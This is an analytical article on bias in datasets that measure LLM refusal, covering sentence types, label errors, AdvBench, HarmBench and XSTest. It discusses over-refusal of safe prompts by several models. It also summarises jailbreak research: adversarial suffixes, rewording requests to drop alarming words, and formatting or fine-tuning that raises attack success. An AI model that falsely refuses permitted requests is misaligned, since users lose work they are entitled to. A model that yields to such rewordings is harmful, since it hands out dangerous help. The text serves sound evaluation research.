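# Sentence-type and label bias in datasets for evaluating LLM refusal

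## Sentence types, labels and the scoring of refusal

Developers train large language models (LLMs) to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. A refusal test measures how well this training worked, usually by sending the model a fixed set of prompts and counting the refusals. The make-up of that set can distort the count. Sentence-type bias arises when, for example, nearly all the prompts are commands, although users also phrase their requests as questions or statements. Label bias arises when nearly all the prompts are harmful, or when the dataset mislabels which ones are harmful.

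Every such test combines a set of prompts, a model with its settings, a judge and a reported rate. The judge can be a person, a search for stock phrases or a second LLM. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 or 0. They also distinguish the prompts in the test from the "goal distribution", the wider population of harmful requests that the tester wants to know about. They compare this to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among enrolled patients matters mainly for what it implies about patients outside the trial.

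### Where the prompts come from

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 144 open text datasets on LLM safety from June 2018 to December 2024. Some measure social bias or moral beliefs rather than refusal, but together they give a fair picture of the material available for testing refusal. In 88 datasets, the entries are chat-style prompts (open-ended questions and instructions). Another 24 use multiple-choice questions, and 9, mostly early ones, give the model a text to complete. The review counts questions and instructions together, so it doesn't show how many datasets contain more instructions than questions.

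About half of the datasets (70 of 144) were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who wrote the accompanying papers. Templates, which are sentence frames that a script fills with different words, account for 26. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of LLM-generated prompts. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones. Very few datasets contain messages that users sent to a chatbot of their own accord, and 113 of the 144 are in English only. These practices can easily introduce a bias in sentence type, though they don't prove that one exists. A template repeats the same grammar in every entry, and a dataset that borrows entries from another also takes on its mix of commands and questions.

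### Sentence type and polarity

Linguists use the term *mood* for the grammatical marking of what a speaker is doing with a sentence. *HarmPot* (2024), a scheme for annotating social media posts, notes a tendency across languages for particular speech acts, such as asking or ordering, to go with particular sentence types. There are exceptions, such as "Could you open the window?", which has the form of a question but functions as a request. When applied to datasets, "sentence type" refers to the form.

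A command (imperative) directs the reader to do something. A question (interrogative) asks for information, a statement (declarative) asserts that something is true, and a conditional makes one situation depend on another, usually with "if". Each can be affirmative or negated, a property called polarity.

| Sentence type | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Include a greeting in the letter. | Do not include a greeting in the letter. |
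| Question | Should the letter include a greeting? | Shouldn't the letter include a greeting? |
| Statement | The letter needs a greeting. | The letter does not need a greeting. |
| Conditional | If the letter includes a greeting, how long should it be? | If the letter does not include a greeting, how should it open? |

The word "affirmation" can refer to either property, since it can mean a sentence without negation or the act of asserting something. An affirmation-only dataset contains affirmative commands or statements, but no questions and no negated sentences. If a model did well on it but badly on negated questions, nobody could tell which of the two gaps was responsible. Some other languages mark the difference more clearly than English does. Among the 51 languages of *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of requests to voice assistants and similar systems, 18 have negative particles that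 occur only with imperative verbs, so a negated command is still visibly a command.

Real prompts can mix the sentence types in the table. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of how phrasing affects flattery in relationship advice, rewrites a message about jealousy in four grammatical moods. In three versions the opening sentence stays a statement and only the closing sentence changes. The conditional version moves the jealousy into an if-clause and ends with a question, so it could count as a conditional or a question. Reporting the share of each sentence type requires a rule for such cases. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, used the final sentence of each prompt to sort training data into commands and questions. A workable rule for conditionals is to count every prompt with a genuine if-clause as conditional, regardless of what follows the clause.

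Klerings and colleagues also vary tense and voice. Grammatical form is a finer category than sentence type because it combines sentence type, tense and voice. "How do people bake bread?", "How did people bake bread?" and "How is bread baked?" are all questions, but each has a different grammatical form.

Some benchmarks use only one sentence type. JailbreakBench, which Klerings and colleagues use as their starting set, pairs 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones on related subjects, and all 200 are commands. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, plus 200 unsafe contrasts, and all 450 are questions.

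### Labels for prompts and labels for answers

A prompt label records whether the model should refuse (yes for a harmful prompt, no for a safe one), while a response label records what the model did. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate function for each judgement. The function for identifying a refusal takes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's input and the model's output. The other takes only the system prompt and the input, and predicts whether the model should refuse. The paper leaves this second function aside because it involves ethical considerations that vary with culture and law.

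Even the first judgement, whether an output is a refusal, needs a convention. In this scheme an output counts as a refusal if the share of annotators who call it one reaches a threshold. With four annotators, a threshold of one half requires two votes and a threshold of three quarters requires three, so the same outputs can yield different refusal rates. The rate also depends on whether partial refusals count. XSTest reports that Meta's Llama 2, run with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, often by declining and then answering anyway. Its false refusal rate is therefore 38% if only full refusals count and 59.6% if partial ones do too.

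Some datasets also label whether a response is harmful, separately from whether it is a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a judge that checks only for harm would miss the mistaken refusal. Klerings and colleagues use the WildGuard classifier as their judge and count an attack as successful only if the classifier rates the response as both compliant and harmful. They therefore count a harmless reply to a harmful prompt the same way as a refusal.

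Prompt labels can be wrong too. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had used in a large comparison of jailbreaks (methods for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse). Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would not violate it. Answers to those last two still raise a model's measured failure rate, which makes the model look less safe than it is. Errors by the judge can raise or lower that rate.

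### The rates

Prompt labels and response labels together give a two-by-two confusion matrix, a term from classifier evaluation. The analogy to a classifier is close. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin et al., 2025) argues that safety training embeds one in the model itself. With refusal as the positive class, the cells are as follows.

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
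| Harmful prompt | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Safe prompt | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers:

ASR = FN / (TP + FN)

The word "attack" need not imply any trick. A plain harmful request that gets an answer counts. The false refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that the model declines, which is also how *QA-LIGN* (2025), a paper on a training method, defines it:

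False refusal rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. ASR@10, the measure that Klerings and colleagues report, is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers at least once in ten attempts. If a prompt has probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, its probability of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is nearly 10% when *p* = 1%. Chu and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31% of their 160 prompts on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of these prompts, at a setting that makes the output very random, and found at least one success for 83%. The judges were not identical, but most of the gap arises because the two studies measured different quantities under the same name.

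To put both kinds of error into one number, researchers often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of refusals that were warranted. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), which equals 1 − ASR. Combined, they give

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses F1 in this way, to weigh refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. Rao and colleagues instead use F1 to grade their refusal-detection judge against human labels. Unlike the two rates above, F1 depends on the proportion of harmful to safe prompts. A model that refuses everything would score 1 on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts alone, 0.62 with the 250 safe prompts added, and 0.17 if there were 2,000 safe prompts instead, even though it behaves the same way in all three cases.

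### The weighted sum and the bias of a benchmark

Suppose that each harmful prompt belongs to exactly one sentence type *t*. Let wₜ be the share of prompts of that type and aₜ the ASR on them. If a set of N prompts contains nₜ of type *t*, and the model answers sₜ of those, then

ASR = Σ sₜ / N = Σ (nₜ / N) × (sₜ / nₜ) = Σ wₜ aₜ

The overall rate is thus a weighted average, and whoever assembles the benchmark sets the weights. Now write bₜ for the shares in the benchmark and uₜ for the shares in the intended use, meaning the requests that the test is supposed to represent. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives the bias:

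Bias = Σ (bₜ − uₜ) aₜ

A hypothetical example shows how large this bias can be. If a model answers 4% of harmful commands, 15% of harmful questions and 30% of harmful conditionals, a benchmark with 90% commands and 10% questions would report an ASR of 5.1%. If users write 50% commands, 40% questions and 10% conditionals, the true ASR is 11%, more than twice the reported figure. For a model that refused questions more readily than commands, the same benchmark could overstate the ASR.

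The bias is zero if the benchmark's shares equal those of the intended use, because every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if the ASR is the same for all types, because the differences between the shares always sum to zero and a constant aₜ drops out. A benchmark made up wholly of commands would therefore produce no bias for a model whose refusals ignored grammar. With only two types, these are the only ways to get zero bias, since the formula reduces to (b₁ − u₁)(a₁ − a₂). With three or more, errors can cancel by chance, but they will generally not cancel for another model. The results of Klerings and colleagues suggest that equal rates are not a safe assumption. In all 16 models they tested, some other grammatical form had a higher ASR@10 than commands.

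Adding more prompts of the same kind will not help, because a larger sample only narrows the random error around the benchmark's own average, which is the wrong average. Reweighting helps if the benchmark has enough prompts of each type to estimate every aₜ and the rates are published separately. Separate rates are scarce. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) observes that evaluations mostly report global refusal behaviour, and that evaluations of safety filters rarely check whether a model accepts one paraphrase of a harmless request and rejects another.

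The formula assumes that aₜ is the same in the benchmark as in use. That assumption fails if, for instance, the benchmark's questions concern milder subjects than users' questions do. The total error then has a second part, the sum of bₜ times the difference between the two rates for each type, which does not come from the mix of sentence types. Matched pairs, which are prompts that differ in sentence type but are otherwise as alike as possible, prevent a difference in subject from being mistaken for an effect of grammar. The choice of uₜ also depends on whose prompts the test is meant to represent. Ordinary users write a mixture of sentence types, but a determined attacker will settle on whichever type works best, so the highest aₜ is a better guide to that case than any average.

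The same identity holds for false refusals, with shares and rates taken over the safe prompts. More problems arise when the harmful and safe prompts come from different sources. *QA-LIGN* and *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, for example, both use separate benchmarks for harmful requests and false refusals. Suppose a tester took the harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which are all commands, and the safe ones from XSTest, which are all questions. A model that refused every command and answered every question would have an ASR of zero, a false refusal rate of zero and a perfect F1 without distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones.

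## AdvBench and HarmBench: repeated commands and repeated wording

AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the most widely used sets of harmful prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026) report in *Intent Laundering* that more than 5,700 papers cite them or their main derivatives. One derivative is JailbreakBench, the all-command set that Klerings and colleagues started from. Peculiarities in the wording of the two older sets can therefore affect results well beyond the papers that use them directly.

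### The making of AdvBench

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, created AdvBench to test an automated attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request so that the model complies. They needed requests that models would normally refuse, so that they could credit any success to the added string. Half of the benchmark consists of 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make a model reproduce word for word. Only the other half consists of requests, which are 500 harmful behaviours "formulated as instructions" on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and discrimination. The released file of behaviours has 520 entries, the number Golchin and Wetter also use.

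A language model wrote most of these entries. Zou and colleagues started with 50 behaviours of their own. They showed five of these, picked at random, to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model trained to answer without refusing, and asked it for ten new ones. They then repeated this with another random five. Generating 500 behaviours this way takes about 50 rounds, all drawing on the same 50 examples. Language models tend to copy the form of their examples as well as the subject, and Zou and colleagues don't mention removing near-duplicates when they describe the procedure, so the dataset is likely to be repetitive.

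Zou and colleagues do not break AdvBench down by sentence type, but they print 15 sample behaviours. By a manual count (not the paper's), all 15 are commands, and nine begin with "create", "develop" or "write". One has a negation in a subordinate clause, but none has a negated main verb. If the other entries are similar, as the phrase "formulated as instructions" suggests, AdvBench contains only affirmative commands. It also contains no safe prompts, so it cannot be used on its own to measure false refusals, although other researchers have since added safe prompts to it.

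AdvBench's original purpose, testing attacks, explains why models do so well on its plain prompts. With no added string, Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.8% for GPT-3.5, 8% for GPT-4, and zero for Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2, over 388 of the behaviours. Such low rates are ideal for testing an attack because they leave room for it to show an effect, but in a refusal test they mean that nearly every model passes and the small differences between models are hard to measure.

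The same paper gives an early sign that wording matters even among commands. Where the attack had failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds per behaviour rewording the readable part of the prompt, and the attack then succeeded on nearly all of the behaviours. Some of these edits only replaced one opening command with another. The prompts were still part of an attack, so the result may not carry over to plain requests, but it suggests that one wording per behaviour is a limited sample.

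### The making of HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* as a common standard for comparing attacks and defences, and used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Of its 510 behaviours, 200 are "standard", meaning short requests with nothing attached. Another 100 are contextual and come with a passage of text that the request refers to, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 110 come with an image. The 400 without images can be used with text-only models.

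Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them then wrote HarmBench's behaviours by hand, as requests that would violate laws or widely held norms. In several passes they removed or altered requests that many people might make for harmless reasons, which they describe as pervasive in earlier sets. This should reduce the mislabelling of borderline prompts as harmful, which is one source of label bias.

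HarmBench does not appear to have more varied sentence types than AdvBench. The researchers modelled its 200 standard behaviours on AdvBench and a similar dataset from a 2023 competition. They publish no count of sentence types either, but the main text quotes six sample requests, including some candidates that they discuss as unsuitable. All six are commands, again by a manual count, though six examples are too few to establish that HarmBench contains no questions.

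Mazeika and colleagues write that studying different phrasings of a behaviour can be highly informative, but they treat rephrasing as a possible part of an attack and not as a feature of the evaluation. This is sensible when an attack method will rewrite the request. It is less suitable when a tester sends the behaviours to a model unchanged, a baseline that the paper calls "direct request". No other part of the test then varies the wording, so the ASR depends on whichever phrasing the dataset's creators happened to choose.

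HarmBench also shows how the composition of a set determines its overall rate. Under direct requests, R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist attacks, answered 1% of the standard behaviours and 48% of the contextual ones. An ordinary Mistral 7B answered 46% and 86%. R2D2's overall rate for the 400 text behaviours was 14.2%, because half of them are standard. This is the weighted sum from the previous section, with kinds of task in place of sentence types. Contextual behaviours differ from standard ones in subject, length and wording, so the gap can't be attributed to grammar. But a benchmark of standard behaviours alone would have made R2D2 look almost perfectly safe against direct requests.

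### Near-duplicates and alarming phrases

AdvBench has 520 entries, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours after removing near-duplicates partly by hand and partly by computer. That is about nine prompts per behaviour.

Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition differently, by computing a similarity score for every pair of prompts within a dataset. A score close to 1 means that two prompts are almost identical. They called a prompt duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a set threshold, and unique otherwise. Since there is no agreed threshold for "too similar", they tried values from 0.7 to 0.99 and compared the results with GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. They cut GSM8K down to the size of each safety dataset, which matters because a prompt in a larger set is more likely to have a close match.

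| | AdvBench | GSM8K, same size | HarmBench | GSM8K, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts duplicated at 0.85 | about 89% | about 6% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Threshold needed for 85% unique | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The share of duplicated AdvBench prompts falls slowly as the threshold rises, from over 70% at 0.9 to over 45% at 0.95 and over 11% at 0.99, where the prompts are nearly identical. HarmBench is much less repetitive, as expected of a set that people wrote by hand with the explicit aim of breadth.

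Golchin and Wetter call the comparison with GSM8K lenient because nobody expects school problems to be unusual or carefully disguised, as real attacks are. But it is rather strict in another respect, because a GSM8K problem usually has several sentences with its own names, objects and quantities, while an AdvBench prompt is a single short sentence about wrongdoing. Short sentences on related subjects will probably score as more similar even without copying. This could explain some of the gap at 0.85, but hardly the 11% of prompts that still have a near-duplicate at 0.99.

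The similarity score also misses some repetition. About 57 AdvBench prompts (11%) are unique at 0.85. Mazeika and colleagues counted 58 behaviours, so if each of these prompts were a separate behaviour, the other 463 would all share one. Their method must therefore have merged many prompts that scored below 0.85, presumably because they ask for the same thing in different words.

Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent single words, word pairs and word triples in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many have strongly negative associations. Some, such as words for theft, are alarming almost anywhere, while others, such as "without getting caught" or "step-by-step instructions", are alarming only in a harmful request. They call all of these "triggering cues" and argue that even minimally skilled attackers would avoid them. That seems plausible for people trying to evade a safety filter,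 but it is less obvious for impulsive or naive users, and the dataset analysis compares AdvBench with mathematics problems, not with messages that malicious users have sent.

Some of the recurring phrases come from the sentence type. A command to produce a text has to name the kind of text, and "tutorial", "blog post", "step-by-step guide" and "social media post" are all among the frequent phrases. A question about the same subject wouldn't need such a noun. Replacing the commands in these two datasets with questions will therefore often remove some of the characteristic vocabulary too, and a tester has to take care not to confuse the two changes.

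### What the rewording result can support

Golchin and Wetter also had a language model rewrite the prompts to remove the alarming language but keep their intent. The mean ASR across ten models rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench, from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench, and from about 4% to 88% on StrongREJECT, which they had not used in designing the procedure. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the result is not limited to old or weakly trained ones.

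Increases this large leave little doubt that a low ASR on the original prompts poorly predicts how a model treats the same aims in other words. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models had been reacting to the cues and not to the underlying intent. This is harder to establish, because the rewriting both replaced loaded vocabulary and moved the people and institutions in a request to a setting outside the real world. A model might have refused a request with neutral vocabulary in the original setting, or answered one with the original vocabulary in the new setting. To separate the two effects, a tester would need a version of each prompt with only the vocabulary changed and another with only the setting changed, in addition to the original and the full rewrite.

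Changing the setting may also change how harmful the reworded request is. Golchin and Wetter tried to guard against this by counting an attack as successful only if an LLM judge rated the answer as both unsafe and practical, meaning that its details would be useful in the real world. This is a reasonable precaution, but the size of the measured increase then depends on how well the judge can recognise practical details in an unfamiliar setting.

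The experiment is even weaker evidence about sentence type. The rewriting did not hold grammar constant, and the paper reports no separate rates for commands and questions, so one cannot infer either that questions are more dangerous than commands or that grammar makes no difference. Matched pairs that differ only in grammar provide much better evidence.

### Why near-duplicates overstate certainty

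Repeated prompts can raise or lower the ASR. Repeating requests that a model always refuses lowers it, which fits Golchin and Wetter's argument that duplication leads to an optimistic evaluation of safety, but repeating requests that the model answers raises it. In either case, near-duplicates make the estimate look more precise than it is, because the second and third versions of a request add little information.

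Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the effective sample size. Suppose that *n* prompts fall into clusters of *m* near-duplicates. Results in different clusters are independent, and results within a cluster have a correlation of *r*. If the result on a single prompt has variance σ², then

Variance of the ASR = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The term σ²/n is the variance for independent prompts. The bracket arises because each prompt also shares a covariance of rσ² with the *m* − 1 others in its cluster. A set of independent prompts with the same variance would have the size

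Effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

When *r* is 0, near-duplicates are as informative as fresh prompts, so the formula returns *n*. When *r* is 1, the model responds the same way to every prompt in a cluster, so the formula returns *n*/*m*, the number of clusters.

If the 520 prompts came in clusters of four with a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to 520 / 3.4, or about 153, independent prompts. The count of 58 distinct behaviours implies clusters of about nine, and at the same correlation AdvBench would be equivalent to about 71 independent prompts. The last column of the following table gives the usual 95% margin of error for a model with a measured ASR of 10%.

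| Assumption | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 520 independent prompts | 520 | ±2.6 points |
| Clusters of 4, r = 0.8 | 153 | ±4.8 points |
| 58 equal clusters, r = 0.8 | 71 | ±7.0 points |

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. A tester could estimate the real value by grouping the prompts by behaviour and checking how often a model refuses all the prompts in a group or answers all of them. The value will differ between models, because a model that is sensitive to small differences in wording may refuse one near-duplicate and answer the next, which lowers *r*. The formula also assumes clusters of equal size. If a few behaviours have dozens of versions and others only one, the effective sample size is smaller than the formula gives when applied to the average cluster size.

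None of this corrects a bias in sentence type, since a set of commands without its near-duplicates is still a set of commands.

### Formatting requests that raise the attack success rate

If Golchin and Wetter are right, the vocabulary of AdvBench makes models look safer than they are. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Many benchmark prompts contain words about the form of the answer, such as a request for a list. Xiao and colleagues call these words the style pattern and the remainder the malicious intent. In a harmless prompt of theirs, "create a list of healthy snacks", the style pattern is "create a list of", and only "healthy snacks" remains without it. They define ASR inflation as the increase in ASR due to style patterns:

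ASR inflation = ASR on the full prompts − ASR on the intents alone

The researchers collected prompts from seven benchmarks, including AdvBench, the standard part of HarmBench and the unsafe half of XSTest. GPT-4o extracted the core intent from each prompt, using only words from the prompt, and a second model checked that the extract still followed from the original. The researchers dropped the 4% of prompts that GPT-4o could not shorten, which left 2,134 pairs of originals and extracts, a third of them from AdvBench and HarmBench. They ran both versions on 36 models from seven families, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

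The full prompts had a higher ASR than the bare intents in 32 of the 36 models (paired t-test, p = 0.0002). On two of the benchmarks, 34 models showed the effect. It was strongest in the Mistral family and weakest in Gemma and Llama, where it was sometimes negative. It did not correlate significantly with model size or release date. Two other judges produced much the same pattern. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues added six formats or styles of their own choosing to 50 intents, and all six raised the ASR.

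The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, because the extraction often changes the grammar as well. Removing the style pattern from "create a list of healthy snacks" leaves a noun phrase, which doesn't ask for anything in particular. Many XSTest questions become commands that the model couldn't carry out, as when "How can I bake bread?" becomes "Bake bread". Some of the measured inflation may therefore reflect the difference between a clear request and a fragment, or between a question and a command. If a model answers a bare noun phrase with a neutral definition, the judge will count no success, though the model has hardly shown more caution. The experiment with added formats is less affected by leftover words from the benchmarks, but it still compares a formatted request with an unformatted phrase.

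Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each part of a text. For each prompt, they subtracted the average attention on the intent from the average attention on the style pattern. Models with a larger difference tended to have more ASR inflation, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.456 (p = 0.006) across 35 models. GPT-4o mini was excluded because its weights are not public. The correlation disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks, including XSTest, where the average ASR was only 3% to begin with. The length of the style pattern had a much weaker correlation with inflation, of 0.129. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

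The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish the instructions they used to tune it, so Xiao and colleagues could check how often the two-word sequences in each style pattern appeared in them. Patterns that produced inflation were significantly more common in the tuning data than patterns that didn't. A model that has seen thousands of harmless requests for lists may have learned to comply with list requests in general.

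To test this directly, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, written as requests for lists in some runs and for poems in others. The ASR rose after training on either format, most sharply when the harmful test prompts had the same format as the training data. Mixing in instructions without a format reduced the increase. Moving the formatting request from the beginning of the prompt to the end made little difference, which suggests that the models had learned more than a reaction to particular opening words. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the result.

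### SafeStyle

SafeStyle, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, addresses the training rather than the benchmark. When fine-tuning a model, developers add 50 examples of safe behaviour, rewritten to match the formats in the rest of the training data. The table shows the change in Llama 3.1 8B's ASR, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on different data. "Ordinary safety examples" keep their original mixture of styles.

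| Fine-tuning data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List requests | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem requests | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | +4.8 | −0.8 | −4.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from having some safety examples. Matching their format to the training data made a large difference for poems and legal documents, but hardly any for lists or for Dolly. The other two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, also kept their original safety on poem requests only with SafeStyle. SafeStyle almost always had a lower ASR than four other defences across the three models and all the kinds of training data. One exception was the Gemma model after training on requests for code, where adding a safety prompt only when the model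 is in use lowered the ASR by 4 points and SafeStyle lowered it by 3. The models followed the requested formats about as well with SafeStyle as with the other defences.

For benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting the ASR for core intents alone and for the same intents combined with various style patterns. Readers could then tell whether one model has a higher ASR than another because it is more likely to help with harmful aims or because it is more likely to follow formatting requests.

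### Two biases in the same prompt

Golchin and Wetter class phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" among the cues that provoke refusals. In the scheme of Xiao and colleagues, these phrases would usually belong to the style pattern, which on average makes compliance more likely. The studies disagree less than they seem to, because Golchin and Wetter never measured the effect of these phrases separately from that of openly criminal vocabulary or a real-world setting. Xiao and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of framing, although they average many kinds of framing together. On present evidence, the large increase after rewording is probably due more to the other changes than to the removal of the framing phrases.

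A single AdvBench prompt can therefore contain words that lower its ASR and words that raise it. The two effects can't simply be added, because the studies used different models, judges and rewritten versions. Each study also has its own standard of comparison. Xiao and colleagues treat the ASR on bare intents as the true rate, and by that standard the published figures are too high. But a bare phrase is also a choice of wording, and they themselves say that formatting requests are common in ordinary users' prompts. The rate with formatting may therefore be more accurate for a test meant to represent those users, while the same AdvBench figure is probably much too low for a test meant to represent attackers who avoid incriminating vocabulary.

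## Harmful prompts only: what changes when safe prompts are added

A model that refuses every request has a perfect F1 on AdvBench and on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. If a tester adds an equal number of safe prompts, the model's F1 drops to 0.67. If a share *h* of the prompts is harmful, its F1 is 2*h* / (1 + *h*).

An F1 of 0.67 still overstates the ability of a model that refuses every prompt. On the same balanced set, a model that refused half the prompts at random would have an F1 of about 0.5, although it would be no worse at distinguishing harmful from safe requests. On harmful prompts alone, F1 gives no information beyond the ASR, because precision is 1 for any model that refuses at least once.

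### Safe rewrites of AdvBench

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used probes to find the part of a model that determines whether it refuses. This required both harmful and safe prompts, so they added 520 safe prompts to the 520 harmful ones in AdvBench. An LLM rewrote each harmful prompt as a safe one, and the researchers checked by hand that the new version was no longer a request for unsafe information and had the same structure as the original. For example, one rewrite is a request for a script that finds and helps fix software vulnerabilities, and it differs from the original only in the script's purpose.

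Because the safe prompts have the same grammar as the harmful ones, a model can't do well on the enlarged AdvBench by refusing commands and answering questions. But this also means that the safe prompts don't broaden the mix of sentence types. They are also repetitive, like the original AdvBench, since near-duplicate harmful prompts will usually have near-duplicate safe versions. Words such as "fix" may also make the safe prompts fairly easy to recognise.

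The researchers ran four open models on all 1,040 prompts, always taking the most probable next word, and used a separate classifier to label each response as a refusal or not. The percentages below are calculated from their confusion matrices.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Error rate, harmful only | Error rate, all prompts | F1, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
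| Llama 2 | 2 of 520 | 72 of 520 | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 of 520 | 21 of 520 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 1 | 30 of 520 | 1 of 520 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 0.97 |
| Granite 3.1 | 33 of 520 | 27 of 520 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 0.94 |

On the harmful prompts, Llama 2 is the best of the four models and makes one fifteenth as many errors as Gemma 1. When the safe prompts are included, Llama 2 is the worst, with 74 errors to Gemma 1's 31. The order of the other three models doesn't change.

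Whether Gemma is therefore the better model depends on how bad each error is. It answered 28 more harmful prompts than Llama 2, while Llama 2 refused 71 more safe ones. If answering a harmful request is more than about 2.5 times as bad as refusing a safe one (71 / 28), Llama 2 is still better on this balanced set. If the two errors are equally bad, Llama 2 would be better if more than about 72% of the prompts were harmful. Röttger and colleagues similarly consider it reasonable in many applications to accept some false refusals in return for a significantly safer model. A tester with only harmful prompts can't make this calculation, because it requires knowing how many safe prompts each model refused.

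These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers chose them because they separate harmful from safe prompts well. The table illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about current models. Some of the errors may also come from the classifier that labelled the responses.

The researchers repeated the test on 500 harmful and 500 safe prompts, randomly sampled from the dataset introduced in *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025). Llama 2 answered only one of the harmful prompts but refused 208 of the safe ones (41.6%), three times its rate on the AdvBench rewrites. Gemma 1 answered 34 harmful prompts and refused 19 safe ones. A false refusal rate thus depends heavily on how the safe prompts were made.

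### XSTest: safe questions with alarming words

Röttger and colleagues wrote the safe questions of XSTest by hand, with some help from dictionaries and GPT-4. There are 25 questions for each of ten types, including words with a second, harmless meaning, figures of speech such as "killing time", violence in video games, definitions, historical events, and private details of fictional characters. A model that refuses such a question has probably reacted to a word rather than the sentence's meaning, which Röttger and colleagues call lexical overfitting.

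They then turned the safe questions into unsafe ones with as few edits as possible. For six of the types, every safe question has its own unsafe counterpart. For the four types on discrimination and privacy, each unsafe question is paired with two safe ones, so there are only 200 unsafe questions. The procedure for AdvBench started with the harmful prompts instead, but both procedures keep the grammar of the safe and unsafe halves similar.

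The next table gives the share of full refusals according to human annotators. Partial refusals are left out.

| Model | Unsafe questions | Safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% |

On the unsafe questions alone, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without its system prompt can't be told apart, although Llama 2 refused more than twice as many safe questions. The original system prompt also looks like a small improvement, because it raised full refusals of unsafe questions by two percentage points, but it raised false refusals by 24 points. Testing only on safe questions would be misleading too. Mistral 7B without a system prompt would be the best model in the table, yet it fully complied with 64% of the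 unsafe questions.

Since the dataset is small and its creators wrote every question with a label in mind, clear labelling mistakes should be rare. Labels that depend on policy are easier to dispute. Of the 16 safe questions that GPT-4 fully refused, 13 concerned private details of fictional characters. Without this type of question, GPT-4's false refusal rate would be 1.3% instead of 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may want its model to be very cautious about privacy, even if it then refuses some harmless questions. They add that a developer might want its model to refuse violent requests in fictional settings, because otherwise users could get almost anything by saying it was for a novel.

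Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest is better at revealing a weakness than at ruling one out. A model may answer all 250 safe questions and still refuse safe requests that are longer, in another language or not phrased as questions. The test has also become easy. Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, answers nearly all the safe questions.

### OR-Bench: borderline prompts in bulk

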